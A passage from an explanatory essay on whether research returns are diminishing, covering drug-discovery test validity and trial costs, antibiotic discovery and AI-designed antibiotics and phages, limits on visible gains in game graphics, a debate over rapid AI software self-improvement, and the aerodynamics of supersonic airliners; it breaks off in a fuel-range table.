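So raising the correlation by 0.1 helps about as much as searching ten times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley find that the better test helps at least this much over much of the range they consider relevant to early drug discovery. They suspect that most researchers would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise, while everyone would notice a tenfold increase in the number of compounds. A larger search barely helps when the test is poor. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 compounds adds only 0.06 standard deviations.

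Errors also compound when a candidate has to pass several tests. In one of their simulations, a tenth of all candidates would work in patients, and each of four tests passes the top tenth. With correlations of 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 9 per cent of those that pass all four tests would not work in patients. With correlations of 0.3, it screens about 739 for each good one, and 52 per cent of those that pass would not work.

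Scannell and Bosley then suggest that the average test might have become worse because good tests fell out of use once they had produced good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted well what would happen in people, so researchers used them to find effective treatments. Once those treatments became cheap generics, companies had no further reason to work on the diseases or use the models. Bad models stayed in use because they had not led to a cure. By 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on cell and animal tests that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

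The arithmetic of the argument is sound, but its account of the history is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how the average predictive validity of drug research changed over the decades. Scannell and Bosley admit that it can't be measured precisely, since that would mean giving many candidates to patients. Some indirect support comes from drugs whose mechanism is backed by human genetics, which are about two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology. Also, much of the recovery after 2010 came from drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which researchers can build good models.

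If the hypothesis is right, AI could help a great deal by predicting what compounds do in patients, but will not help much by only proposing more compounds. Scannell expected the near-term effect to be modest because the data needed to train a predictive system are poor for the diseases that lack good treatments. He wrote this before the most recent AI systems, but better algorithms would only partly make up for the poor data.

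### The length, cost and failure rate of trials

A drug candidate normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly checks safety and dose in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Bringing a drug from discovery to market takes 10 to 15 years, and about 10 per cent of the candidates that enter Phase I are approved. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review from 2026, attributes about 75 per cent of development costs to candidates that fail. Cancer trials last 30 to 40 per cent longer than other trials, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*.

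Estimates of the cost per drug vary from $161 million to $4.54 billion, mostly because researchers count different things. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates an average of $172.7 million for a drug that succeeds, for 2000–2018. Including the drugs that fail raises this to $515.8 million, and adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million. Estimates also depend on which companies are studied. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares Wouters and colleagues' median of $985.3 million, based on public data on mostly small and medium-sized companies, with DiMasi and colleagues' average of about $2.8 billion, based on confidential data on ten large ones.

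Most of the direct cost of developing a drug comes after discovery. The Century of Biology cites a report for the US health department in which work before human trials makes up 7 per cent of direct costs and the three trial phases about 68 per cent. Trials also cost far more per patient than they used to. George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the biotech company Regeneron, recalled paying about $10,000 per trial patient when the company started in 1988, compared with as much as $500,000 now.

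Making discovery cheaper would save at most 7 per cent, but AI could save more by improving the candidates that enter trials. On Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, failures add about $343 million to the cost of each successful drug. If better candidates halved that amount, the total cost per successful drug would fall by a third, even if each trial remained as slow and expensive as before.

Early results suggest that AI-discovered drugs succeed much more often than usual in Phase I trials, but at about the usual rate in Phase II. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes among the 24 drugs that had completed Phase I, and 4 among the 10 that had completed Phase II. This pattern would make sense if AI is already good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not yet at choosing the right biological mechanism. However,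 ten drugs are too few to support a confident conclusion, and companies may have started with easier targets.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is a more ambitious test of AI because Insilico Medicine used it both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The trial was small and short, so a larger, longer one is needed to show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

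### How soil screening ran into old antibiotics

Antibiotics help separate these explanations because the tests for them are unusually good. The microbe that makes a patient ill will also grow in a dish and infect a mouse, so researchers can see early whether a compound kills it. Yet nearly all antibiotics date from before 1970, according to Scannell. Something other than bad tests must therefore have caused the slowdown in antibiotics, even if bad tests caused it elsewhere.

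Most of the early antibiotics came from soil. Around 1940, the microbiologist Selman Waksman at Rutgers University began to search systematically for antibiotics among actinomycetes, soil bacteria that make chemicals which kill other microbes. His team spread diluted soil on a plate and placed the colonies that grew next to a disease-causing microbe. A clear ring around a colony meant it was releasing something that stopped the microbe from growing. The team then grew more of that strain, purified the active chemical and tested it in animals. In 1943 this led to streptomycin, the first effective drug for tuberculosis, and other laboratories and companies soon copied the method.

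It became less productive because some antibiotics are far more common in soil than others. The microbiologist Richard Baltz published estimates of how often a random actinomycete makes each one. The table gives these estimates as rough powers of ten, with the number of producers expected among 10,000 strains.

| Antibiotic | Discovered | Strains that make it | Expected among 10,000 strains |
|---|---|---|---|
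| Streptothricin | 1940s | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Streptomycin | 1940s | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Vancomycin | 1950s | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Daptomycin | 1980s | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |

A laboratory that screened 10,000 strains in the early 1940s would have found streptothricin and streptomycin many times over. If it screened another 10,000 ten years later, it would find the same two again and have about a one in ten chance of finding vancomycin. It would have to screen 10 million strains to expect one that makes daptomycin, and about a million of those would make streptothricin, which is too toxic for general use in people. Researchers would have to recognize and discard the repeats before they noticed anything new.

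This closely matches Thorstad's pond analogy for fishing out. Researchers found the common antibiotics first, and each rarer one took ten to a thousand times as many attempts. No change in prices or regulation would have altered how often each antibiotic occurs.

But the frequencies apply only to bacteria that grow on ordinary laboratory plates, and about 99 per cent of soil bacteria do not. In 2015, a team led by Kim Lewis at Northeastern University reported growing some of the others in a device with tiny chambers that they put back into the soil. They tested extracts from about 10,000 strains and found teixobactin, which kills several dangerous bacteria in a new way. So the old method had exhausted the easy discoveries among bacteria that grow on plates, but it could not find antibiotics made by bacteria that don't. But teixobactin does not work against most of the bacteria for which doctors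 most need new drugs.

### Why some bacteria keep drugs out

Those bacteria are mostly *Gram-negative*, a group that includes *E. coli* and many causes of hospital infections. Gram-positive bacteria, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, which causes many skin infections, have one membrane surrounded by a thick but porous wall. Gram-negative bacteria have a second, outer membrane.

A drug has to get through both membranes, which favour opposite properties. The outer membrane has a dense surface layer of sugars and fats that greasy molecules cross only slowly. Small, water-soluble molecules can get in through narrow channels called porins, but these exclude most molecules heavier than about 600 daltons, roughly the weight of 33 water molecules. The inner membrane lets greasy molecules through more easily than water-soluble ones. Even a molecule that gets through both may not stay inside for long,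 because the bacteria have pumps that push out a wide range of chemicals.

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tried to replace soil screening with genomics but found few promising compounds. Scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, which allowed companies to look for genes that bacteria need to survive and then for chemicals that block the proteins those genes make. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) reports that between 1995 and 2001 GSK evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 67 screening campaigns against individual proteins, each with between 260,000 and 530,000 compounds. Sixteen campaigns produced hits, and only five produced leads, meaning compounds promising enough to develop further. The success rate was four to five times lower than for GSK's targets in other diseases.

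Many compounds blocked the isolated protein but had no effect on living bacteria, often because they could not get into the cell or stay there. GSK also tested about half a million compounds directly on whole bacteria. Most of the compounds that killed *S. aureus* damaged membranes indiscriminately, which would harm human cells as well, and the screen against *E. coli* yielded nothing useful.

These results suggest that good antibiotics were scarce among the compounds GSK owned. They are hard to explain by a lack of money or by bad tests, since GSK paid for a large programme and a whole-bacterium test predicts well whether a drug will kill an infection. GSK's chemists had made most of the compounds for human targets, and the compounds tended to be greasier than molecules that enter Gram-negative bacteria. GSK had therefore searched only a small and badly chosen part of the possible compounds,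 so we can't infer from its failure how many good antibiotics exist elsewhere.

A later success came in 2024, when researchers at Roche and Harvard University described zosurabalpin, a drug candidate that stops the Gram-negative bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* from building its outer membrane. Roche found the starting point for the drug among about 45,000 large ring-shaped molecules, a type that few companies would have had in their libraries. This supports the view that the kind of molecules in a library can matter more than their number.

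### Why a new antibiotic may not sell

A successful antibiotic also faces an unusually bad market. A patient might take a drug for high blood pressure every day for decades, but most courses of antibiotics last a week or two. Old antibiotics are cheap and still cure most infections. When a new one reaches the market, doctors try to reserve it for infections that resist everything else, because bacteria evolve resistance faster the more people use it. This is sensible for public health, but the best new drugs therefore sell slowly while their patents are still valid.

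The American company Achaogen is the standard example. In June 2018, it won FDA approval for plazomicin, a drug for complicated urinary tract infections, including some caused by highly resistant bacteria. First-year sales were less than $1 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Melinta, which had four antibiotics on the market, filed for bankruptcy that December. AstraZeneca, Sanofi and Novartis had already given up most of their antibiotic research between 2016 and 2018.

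Some governments have tried to pay for antibiotics differently. Since 2022, the National Health Service in England has paid a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for access to each of two antibiotics, so the companies that sell them earn the same amount even if doctors keep the drugs in reserve. But England is a small part of the world market, so its payments alone can't make a new antibiotic profitable.

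Little research into new antibacterial drugs is under way. In October 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) counted 90 antibacterial agents in clinical trials, down from 97 two years earlier. Only 50 were conventional antibiotics, and the others included phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and antibodies. The WHO considered 15 of the 90 innovative, and only five of these worked against at least one of the bacteria that it ranks as most critical. By comparison, Scannell put the number for cancer in 2018 at about 1,500 compounds.

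Some new antibiotics do reach patients. In 2025, the FDA approved GSK's gepotidacin, the first oral antibiotic from a new class for urinary tract infections in nearly 30 years. Later that year, it approved zoliflodacin, also from a new class, for gonorrhoea. A non-profit, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, had sponsored its Phase III trial. Many other recent approvals, such as sulbactam–durlobactam in 2023 and aztreonam–avibactam in 2025, combine an older type of antibiotic with a second drug that disables the bacteria's defences against it.

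New antibiotics are scarce both because they are hard to find and because they are unprofitable to sell. GSK's campaigns ended with five leads, rather than a stock of good compounds that the company chose not to develop, so the market cannot be the only obstacle. Discovery cannot be the only obstacle either, because Achaogen went bankrupt within a year of getting a useful drug approved. The two problems reinforce each other, since a long and uncertain search is only worth paying for if the potential profit is large.

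The evidence that new antibiotics are hard to find is strong for Gram-negative bacteria, since well-funded searches failed before most large companies left the field. For Gram-positive bacteria, researchers keep finding new candidates, and the main obstacle is that doctors already have several good drugs. In both cases, the drop in approvals since the 1960s exaggerates the difficulty, because companies have also reduced their research effort. The sixty-year fall in drugs approved per dollar of research (Eroom's law) can't give a value of β for drugs either, because it reflects stricter rules, competition from generics and poor choices of method as well as harder problems.

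### Antibiotics found or designed with AI

AI has mostly helped with the search for compounds, the stage at which GSK failed. The best-known early result is halicin, which Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 2020. They tested 2,335 compounds on *E. coli* and found 120 that slowed its growth. They then trained a neural network on the results to estimate, from a molecule's structure, how likely the molecule was to slow the bacterium's growth.

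The researchers applied the network to about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates and tested the 99 that it ranked highest. Of these, 51 slowed the growth of *E. coli*, about ten times the hit rate in the original set. They chose halicin, once studied as a diabetes treatment, because it looked unlike known antibiotics and the network predicted that it would not be very toxic. Halicin killed many resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared *A. baumannii* infections in mice. The network also ranked over 107 million molecules from an online database. The researchers tested 23 of them, and eight worked.

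In this approach, researchers still search among molecules that somebody has made or listed. Collins's group went further in 2025, using generative AI to design new ones. For gonorrhoea, as eWeek's *MIT's Antibiotics Breakthrough* explains, they started with a chemical fragment that harms the bacterium and had the AI build complete molecules around it. For MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*, they had the AI design molecules without a starting fragment. They then used other models to remove designs that seemed toxic, ineffective or too similar to existing antibiotics.

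Difficulty making the molecules severely limited both searches. According to MIT, the gonorrhoea search produced about 7 million candidates. The team chose 80 of them to be synthesized, but chemical suppliers could make only two. One of these, NG1, worked very well and blocks a protein that no existing antibiotic targets. The MRSA search produced over 29 million candidates, of which the team selected about 90 and managed to make 22. Six of these, including DN1, strongly inhibited resistant *S. aureus*.

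NG1 and DN1 killed their target bacteria in dishes and cleared infections in mice. At the time, the researchers expected human trials to be at least one to two years away, according to Sugg, in *AI has created an antibiotic to help fight gonorrhoea and skin infections*. Halicin, now more than six years old, does not appear to have entered human trials either. AI has made promising compounds easier to find, including some against Gram-negative bacteria, but there is no evidence yet on whether they are safe and effective in people. Their developers will also have to sell them in the market that bankrupted Achaogen.

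The first AI-designed treatment for a resistant infection to reach a patient seems to have used phages. Each phage infects only certain strains of bacteria, so doctors may need weeks or months to find one that matches a patient's infection. In October 2026, the start-up Radical Numerics announced that a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection had received phages designed with its AI model, Omnii-1. The FDA had authorized the treatment as compassionate use, which allows seriously ill patients to receive unapproved treatments.

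TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) compares this with earlier work by some of the company's founders. They had used AI to write 700,000 candidates for whole phage genomes, and 16 of the 285 they made produced working viruses. With Omnii-1, the company changed only the protein that the well-known phage T7 uses to attach to bacteria. When the model altered 11 to 15 of the protein's amino acids, about 70 per cent of the variants still produced working phages, compared with about 5 per cent for random changes. Of 6,694 variants with measurable activity, 2,161 performed better than the original.

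The designed phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in a dish, but the company has not disclosed what happened to the patient. IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* notes that the work has not been peer reviewed, and quotes the microbiologist Brandon Berryhill's warning that laboratory experiments can't reliably predict how such a phage behaves in a complex human infection. The Week's *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus* reports that the Harvard microbiologist Michael Baym described his first impulse as sceptical, and that the company says it intends to publish the results. Even a full recovery would be weak evidence that the phages worked, because a single patient provides no comparison group.

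## Video game graphics: when large technical gains become hard to see

The graphics chip in Sony's PlayStation 4, released in 2013, could do about 1.8 trillion calculations a second. The chip in the PlayStation 5, released in 2020, could do about 10.3 trillion. Yet Shawn Layden, who ran Sony's game studios for much of the time between the two releases, thinks few people notice the improvement. According to the games site GamesRadar, he said that "only dogs can hear the difference now".

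Whether graphics have stagnated depends on whether one measures output by how much the hardware computes or by how much better the game looks to a player. The input could be the computing work behind each image or the money spent on each game. Computing work is simpler to analyze, because one can calculate when adding more stops making a visible difference.

### Why extra computation becomes invisible

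Games build objects out of flat polygons, usually triangles, so a round object with too few polygons has an angular outline. Suppose a character's head appears on screen as a circle with a radius of 200 pixels. If the outline has n straight edges, it misses the true circle by at most 200 × (1 − cos(π/n)) pixels. Doubling the edges in both directions across the surface takes about four times as many polygons.

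| Edges around the outline | Relative number of polygons | Largest error, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.24 |

The first fourfold increase in polygons removes an error of more than 11 pixels, which anyone would notice, while the last removes less than one pixel. In 2008, a reader commenting on Juul's *Are game graphics at a point of diminishing returns?* wrote that adding polygons used to make games look much better but that the improvement had become much less noticeable. Extra polygons still help with hair, leaves and rubble, which have far more fine detail than a smooth head.

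The eye limits how much screen resolution a viewer can see. A person with normal vision can distinguish details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. A 65-inch 4K television is about 1.44 metres wide and has 3,840 pixels across, so each pixel is 0.375 millimetres wide. A pixel of that width spans one arcminute at a distance of about 1.3 metres (0.375 millimetres divided by 0.00029, the tangent of one arcminute). From further away, neighbouring pixels blur together.

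For the older 1080p standard, which has half as many pixels across, the distance is 2.6 metres, so someone on a sofa 2.5 metres from the screen is almost at the limit with 1080p. Moving to 4K quadruples the number of pixels for a gain they can barely see, and moving to 8K would quadruple it again with no further visible gain. The limit isn't exact, since some people have sharper eyes and jagged edges are easier to spot when they move. Virtual reality headsets are much further from the limit. One that covers 100 degrees of vision would need about 6,000 pixels across for each eye, and most have far fewer.

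Raising the frame rate also brings smaller and smaller gains. Going from 30 to 60 frames a second shortens each frame by 17 milliseconds, while going from 90 to 120 shortens it by less than 3. GamesRadar reports from a later interview that Layden believes most people can't tell 90 frames a second from 120.

Players could still easily see improvements in lighting, but these take an enormous amount of computation. *Ray tracing* works out the colour of each pixel by following the paths that light takes through a scene. Light can reach a point from countless directions, so the program picks some paths at random and averages the results. With too few paths, the image looks grainy because neighbouring pixels happen to get different samples.

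The average of N independent samples, each with a standard deviation of σ, has a standard deviation of σ/√N. Four samples therefore halve the noise, 16 cut it to a quarter, and 10,000 cut it to 1 per cent of its original level. The elasticity of noise with respect to computing work is −0.5, however fast the computer is. A film studio can spend hours on one frame, but a game that runs at 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds.

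### What the biggest games cost

Game budgets have risen steeply over the console generations. Andrew Gavin, a co-founder of the studio Naughty Dog, recalled in 2025 that *Crash Bandicoot* (1996), for the first PlayStation, cost $1.6 million and that *Jak and Daxter* (2001), for the PlayStation 2, cost about $15 million. The same studio's *The Last of Us Part II* (2020), for the PlayStation 4, cost around $220 million, roughly 80 times as much as *Crash Bandicoot* after adjusting for inflation.

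Publishers rarely disclose budgets, so most of the recent figures come from court documents or stolen files. Axios' *PlayStation games cost as much as movie blockbusters to make* (2023) took two from a badly redacted document in the court case over Microsoft's purchase of the publisher Activision. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty's development budget ballooned by $250 million* covers three more from an Activision filing in a different case. The Spider-Man and Wolverine figures come from files that hackers stole from Insomniac Games, a studio owned by Sony. Kotaku's *What Hacked Files Tell Us About The Studio Behind Spider-Man 2* and the trade site Game World Observer describe those files.

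| Game | Release | Development cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops III* | 2015 | over $450 million |
| *Marvel's Spider-Man* | 2018 | a little over $100 million |
| *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare* | 2019 | over $640 million |
| *The Last of Us Part II* | 2020 | about $220 million |
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops Cold War* | 2020 | over $700 million |
| *Horizon Forbidden West* | 2022 | $212 million |
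| *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* | 2023 | about $300 million |
| *Marvel's Wolverine* | planned when the files leaked | $305 million |
| *Marvel's Spider-Man 3* | planned when the files leaked | $385 million |

These figures are not strictly comparable. For example, the Call of Duty budgets include a year of new content after release but leave out marketing, which can cost nearly as much as development. GamesRadar's *The total cost of the biggest games now reportedly tops $1 billion* cites a 2023 report by the UK's competition regulator, in which one publisher had spent $660 million developing a game and almost $550 million marketing it. According to the same report, a major new game cost $200 million or more to develop, compared with $50–150 million five years earlier.

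The teams are also large. About 200 people worked on *The Last of Us Part II* and more than 300 on *Horizon Forbidden West*. The first game took 70 months, according to GamesRadar's *PlayStation accidentally reveals $200m+ development costs for Horizon Forbidden West*. *Spider-Man 2* had 264 developers at its peak and another 116 managers, IT staff and other support workers. These numbers leave out many contractors. GamesRadar's *Activision says it develops so much content for Call of Duty* reports a claim that Activision typically used about 15 outside partners on a $100 million game.

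Sales have not kept up with costs in the one series with several data points. *Black Ops III* sold 43 million copies and *Black Ops Cold War* 30 million, so the development cost per copy rose from about $10 to about $23. This comparison slightly overstates the increase, because the newer game had less time to sell before Activision gave the figures to the court in 2024.

Most of this money pays for making content rather than for research. The 314 minutes of cinematic scenes in *Spider-Man 2* cost over $40 million, or about $130,000 a minute. A faster console can display more detailed streets and faces, but artists and animators have to produce them. So dividing improvements in graphics by game budgets doesn't give research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it. The budgets show what a studio spends to turn better technology into a better-looking game.

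### Whether players pay for realism

Some developers doubt that players notice the graphical improvements that bigger budgets pay for. In one of the leaked presentations, Insomniac's staff asked whether three times the investment in *Spider-Man 2* was "evident to anyone who plays the game". The game designer Randy Smith argues in TechSpot's *Thief designer says the graphics arms race should have stopped* (2026) that the race for better graphics should have ended with *Alan Wake* (2010). Jacob Navok, a former Square Enix executive whose seven-year-old son plays *Minecraft*, *Roblox* and *Fortnite*, thinks that high-fidelity graphics now matter mainly to a vocal group of players in their 40s and 50s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming industry insiders say cutting-edge graphics cost too much to make*.

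Data on what young people play fit Navok's impression. Ben Porter of the market research company Newzoo told a developers' conference in 2026 that the world's most popular games are no longer the most realistic. Gamewave's *L'industrie du jeu vidéo menacée par la nouvelle génération de joueurs* reports his estimate that a *Roblox* player is about 40% as likely as the average player to play *Monster Hunter Wilds*, a big-budget action game. But *Roblox* is free and lets children play with their friends, and Gamewave adds that these players have plenty of time and little money, so they might like realistic graphics but be unable to afford them.

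Expensive games can still sell very well. The analyst Michael Pachter estimated that Sony made close to $300 million in profit on each of *The Last of Us Part II* and *Horizon Forbidden West*. *Spider-Man 2* needed 7.2 million full-price sales to break even and had reached 6.1 million within about three weeks. The strongest recent example is *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Sam Smith (2026) reports in *GTA VI’s launch causes 26% drop in live-service game attention* that it drew a record 31.4 per cent of all measured gaming attention in its launch week, largely away from games that companies update continually.

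None of these examples isolates the effect of graphics, because expensive games also have longer stories, larger worlds and famous characters. *Roblox* and *Minecraft* players also play *Grand Theft Auto V*, which Multiplayer.it's *I giocatori di Minecraft e Roblox non sono interessati a grafica* places somewhere between traditional blockbusters and continually updated games. The game first came out in 2013, which suggests that the series attracts many people for reasons other than graphics.

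Insomniac's own catalogue offers a somewhat better comparison. *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* (2020) is shorter than the 2018 game and has the same setting. It sold over 10 million copies on a budget of $90 million, according to Kotaku, though Game World Observer gives its total cost as $156 million. Even at the higher figure, a smaller game with similar graphics earned a large profit. Insomniac concluded that games of this size were worth making and wanted to keep its future blockbusters to $350 million or less, which is how a company behaves near the commercial optimum.

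### Ray tracing and neural rendering

Better technology has continued to produce visible gains where the old methods were weakest, above all in lighting. In older games, developers usually calculated a scene's lighting in advance and stored it, which works badly if walls collapse or the sun moves. In 2018, the chip company Nvidia launched the first consumer graphics cards with dedicated ray-tracing hardware, which can recalculate reflections and shadows as the scene changes. But the difference isn't always obvious. Layden said in Dark Horizons' *Layden* that a player with sunlight on the television won't see any ray tracing.

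Other visible gains have reached players slowly, sometimes years after they were first demonstrated, because games take so long to make. In May 2020, Epic Games demonstrated its Unreal Engine 5 on a PlayStation 5, with extremely detailed rock surfaces and indirect lighting that changed as the player moved. More than five years later, players were asking online why no game looked as good, according to Creative Bloq's *Will games in 2026 finally look as good as this old PS5*. Developers replied that a full game has much more to handle than a short demonstration, and that some games begun with the new engine would not appear until 2026. Other people thought a few games had already matched the demo.

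The biggest change in method is that graphics cards no longer calculate most of the picture directly. Nvidia's DLSS uses a neural network to construct a sharp image from a smaller one, earlier frames, and a record of how objects moved between frames. A game can render at 1080p and display at 4K, so it calculates a quarter of the pixels. DLSS can also insert whole frames between the rendered ones, up to three per rendered frame in 2025 and up to five in 2026. With 1080p rendering and five inserted frames, the card calculates only one in 24 of the displayed pixels directly.

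Neural networks can also reduce the grain in ray-traced images. If a network can make an image with four samples per pixel look as clean as one with 400, it has cut the noise tenfold, which would otherwise take 100 times the computation. The σ/√N rule still applies to the samples, but the network has learned what surfaces and shadows usually look like and can fill in much of what is missing. It sometimes fills in the wrong detail, and fine details can smear or flicker. Inserted frames also make motion look smoother but don't make the game respond faster to the player.

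AI models can now generate playable worlds without polygons. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces each frame from a text description, the previous frames and the player's movements. It ran at 24 frames a second in 720p, well below the standard of an ordinary console game, and its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. Google opened a version to some paying subscribers in January 2026, with a limit of 60 seconds per session. Systems like this matter more for cost than for picture quality, because if they improve enough, a studio could describe a street instead of paying artists to build it.

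The company behind *Roblox*, a game known for its simple graphics, is also moving towards realism. *Roblox Reality brings greater realism to Roblox graphics* (Takahashi, 2026) covers a September presentation of the company's new rendering. The company presumably thinks at least some players would enjoy more realistic graphics, as long as they don't cost much more.

### Cannell's argument from game programmers

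In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the AI researcher Cannell (2023) uses the history of games to argue that programmers quickly reach the limit of what a given machine can do. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI could become vastly more intelligent than people within hours or days. Such an AI could not build new chips that quickly, so most of the improvement would have to come from better software on existing hardware.

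Cannell uses the idea of a *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. A young field starts far from its frontier, so engineers can make programs faster without making much else worse. Later, faster programs have to use more memory, for example, or be less accurate. In games, each new generation of hardware moved the frontier outwards, and programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the engines for *Doom* and *Quake*, soon caught up with it. Cannell says that even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get Unreal Engine 5 running on an Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Similarly, he doesn't expect a smarter programmer to suddenly improve AI software by many orders of magnitude.

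This argument is about how much software can get out of each calculation, not what players can see, so the shrinking visible difference between consoles isn't evidence for or against it. If he is right, research on a fixed machine has sharply diminishing returns, and programmers need better hardware to make further progress.

However, the Atari example only rules out enormous gains from software. A PlayStation 5 does more than ten million times as many calculations a second as an Atari 2600, and no programmer could make up that difference. The example doesn't show whether better software could make a machine 10 or 100 times as effective. Cannell says he has found room for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement in AI, though he thinks reaching powerful AI would use up much of it. If an AI improved its software a hundredfold over a year, that would be a drastic acceleration and still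 be consistent with his main claim.

Programmers could also exhaust the Atari's possibilities unusually easily, because it had only 128 bytes of working memory. Modern graphics cards leave much more room for better software. Nvidia's 2025 version of DLSS also runs on the cards that the company sold in 2018, and it reconstructs a better image on them than the original software did. In this case, at least, researchers were still finding substantial improvements seven years after the hardware came out. Whether AI software is more like the Atari or the graphics card is an empirical question that the history of games can't settle.

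### Whether research slowed or its results lost value

Graphics research kept producing technical gains. Consoles became several times faster with each generation, ray tracing moved from films into games, and neural networks made much of the computation for random sampling unnecessary. Some of this progress was expensive, because it relied on growth in chip density that took more and more researchers to sustain. But the largest decline was in how much players benefited from each further improvement of the same kind.

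Premise 1 of the sceptical argument (more research has produced smaller gains) therefore holds for graphics if gains are measured by what players notice, but it is mostly false if they are measured by what the hardware can compute. Premise 2, that the remaining advances are harder, explains little of the visible slowdown. Engineers know how to add more polygons and pixels, but there is little reason to, because players won't see the difference. Ray tracing is closer to what the sceptics describe, because each halving of noise takes four times the work, but a change of method avoided much of that extra work.

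Graphics could still improve in ways players would notice. In an interview reported by TechSpot, Layden said the next real leap would be perfectly realised human actors whom the player completely controls, and that he doesn't expect it in his lifetime. More research, by people or AI, could bring that closer or make a game like *Spider-Man 2* much cheaper to produce, but it could not make 8K look any better than 4K from a sofa 2.5 metres away.

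## Supersonic flight: physics, law and demand

Any passenger would notice a flight that took half as long, but airliners still cruise at about the speed they reached in 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered regular service. The 707 flew at roughly Mach 0.8, or 80 per cent of the speed of sound. The Boeing 747 followed in 1970 at about Mach 0.85, and the newest long-haul airliners, the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, fly no faster. The most common short-haul jets are slightly slower than the 707.

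Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, was the main exception. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, cruised at Mach 2.02 and flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. In 1962 the two governments expected to spend well under £200 million on development. They eventually spent between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, depending on what one counts, and built 20 aircraft. British Airways and Air France flew seven each, and no other airline bought any.

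In 1997, a return ticket between New York and London on Concorde cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest scheduled fare. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Concorde resumed passenger flights in November 2001, but Air France and British Airways retired it in 2003, citing weak ticket sales and rising maintenance costs.

Airliner cruising speed has barely increased since 1958, so if speed is the measure of output, research productivity has been close to zero, however much effort went in. But this supports the sceptical argument only if people kept trying to make airliners faster and found it too hard. They might instead have stopped because the law banned supersonic flight on the most useful routes, or because too few passengers would pay for it.

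### Why drag rises near the speed of sound

An aircraft pushes air aside as it flies, and the resulting changes in pressure spread at the speed of sound (Mach 1). Below Mach 1 they travel ahead of the aircraft, so the air starts to move out of the way before the aircraft arrives. Above Mach 1 they can't get ahead and pile up into *shock waves*, thin layers in which the air's pressure and temperature rise sharply. Making these waves takes energy, so the engines have to overcome an extra force called *wave drag*. This drag begins slightly below Mach 1, because air speeds up as it passes over the wing and becomes supersonic there first. It is the main reason ordinary airliners fly no faster than about Mach 0.85.

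Part of the wave drag comes from the aircraft's bulk. For a slender body with the best possible shape, this part is

D = (9π/2) × q × (S/l)²

where S is the largest cross-section, l is the length, and q is half the density of the air times the speed squared. A body twice as long with the same cross-section has a quarter of the drag, so supersonic aircraft are long and thin. Concorde was 62 metres long, yet its cabin had room for only two seats on each side of the aisle.

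Lift creates wave drag too. The *lift-to-drag ratio* is the weight an aircraft can hold up for each unit of thrust. Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist whose research shaped Concorde's wing, proposed a rule of thumb for the best ratio that a good design could reach at Mach number M:

L/D = 4(M + 3)/M

This rule gives a lift-to-drag ratio of about 18 at Mach 0.85 and 10 at Mach 2. The 747 reaches about 17, close to the rule, while Concorde reached about 7.1 at its cruising speed. A better design might therefore improve on Concorde by up to 40 per cent, but would still fall far short of an ordinary airliner.

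Heat also limits speed. At Mach 2.02, air that comes to rest against the nose reaches about 120°C, close to the most that Concorde's aluminium could withstand for thousands of hours. At Mach 3, the air would reach over 330°C, and the aircraft would need to be built from titanium or steel.

### What speed gains and what drag takes back

Engineers estimate how far an aircraft can cruise with the Breguet range equation:

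R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀/W₁)

V is the speed, and c is the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust. W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, which differ by the fuel it burns. The table uses commonly published values for Concorde and for a 747-400 with General Electric engines. The last row applies the equation to the 5,550 kilometres between London and New York, leaving out the climb and the reserve fuel.

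| | Concorde | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, V | 2,145 km/h | 903 km/h |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust, c | 1.195 | 0.605 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7.14 | 17 |
| (V/c) × (L/D) | 12,800 km | 25,400 km |
| Fuel as a share of starting weight | 35% | 20% |

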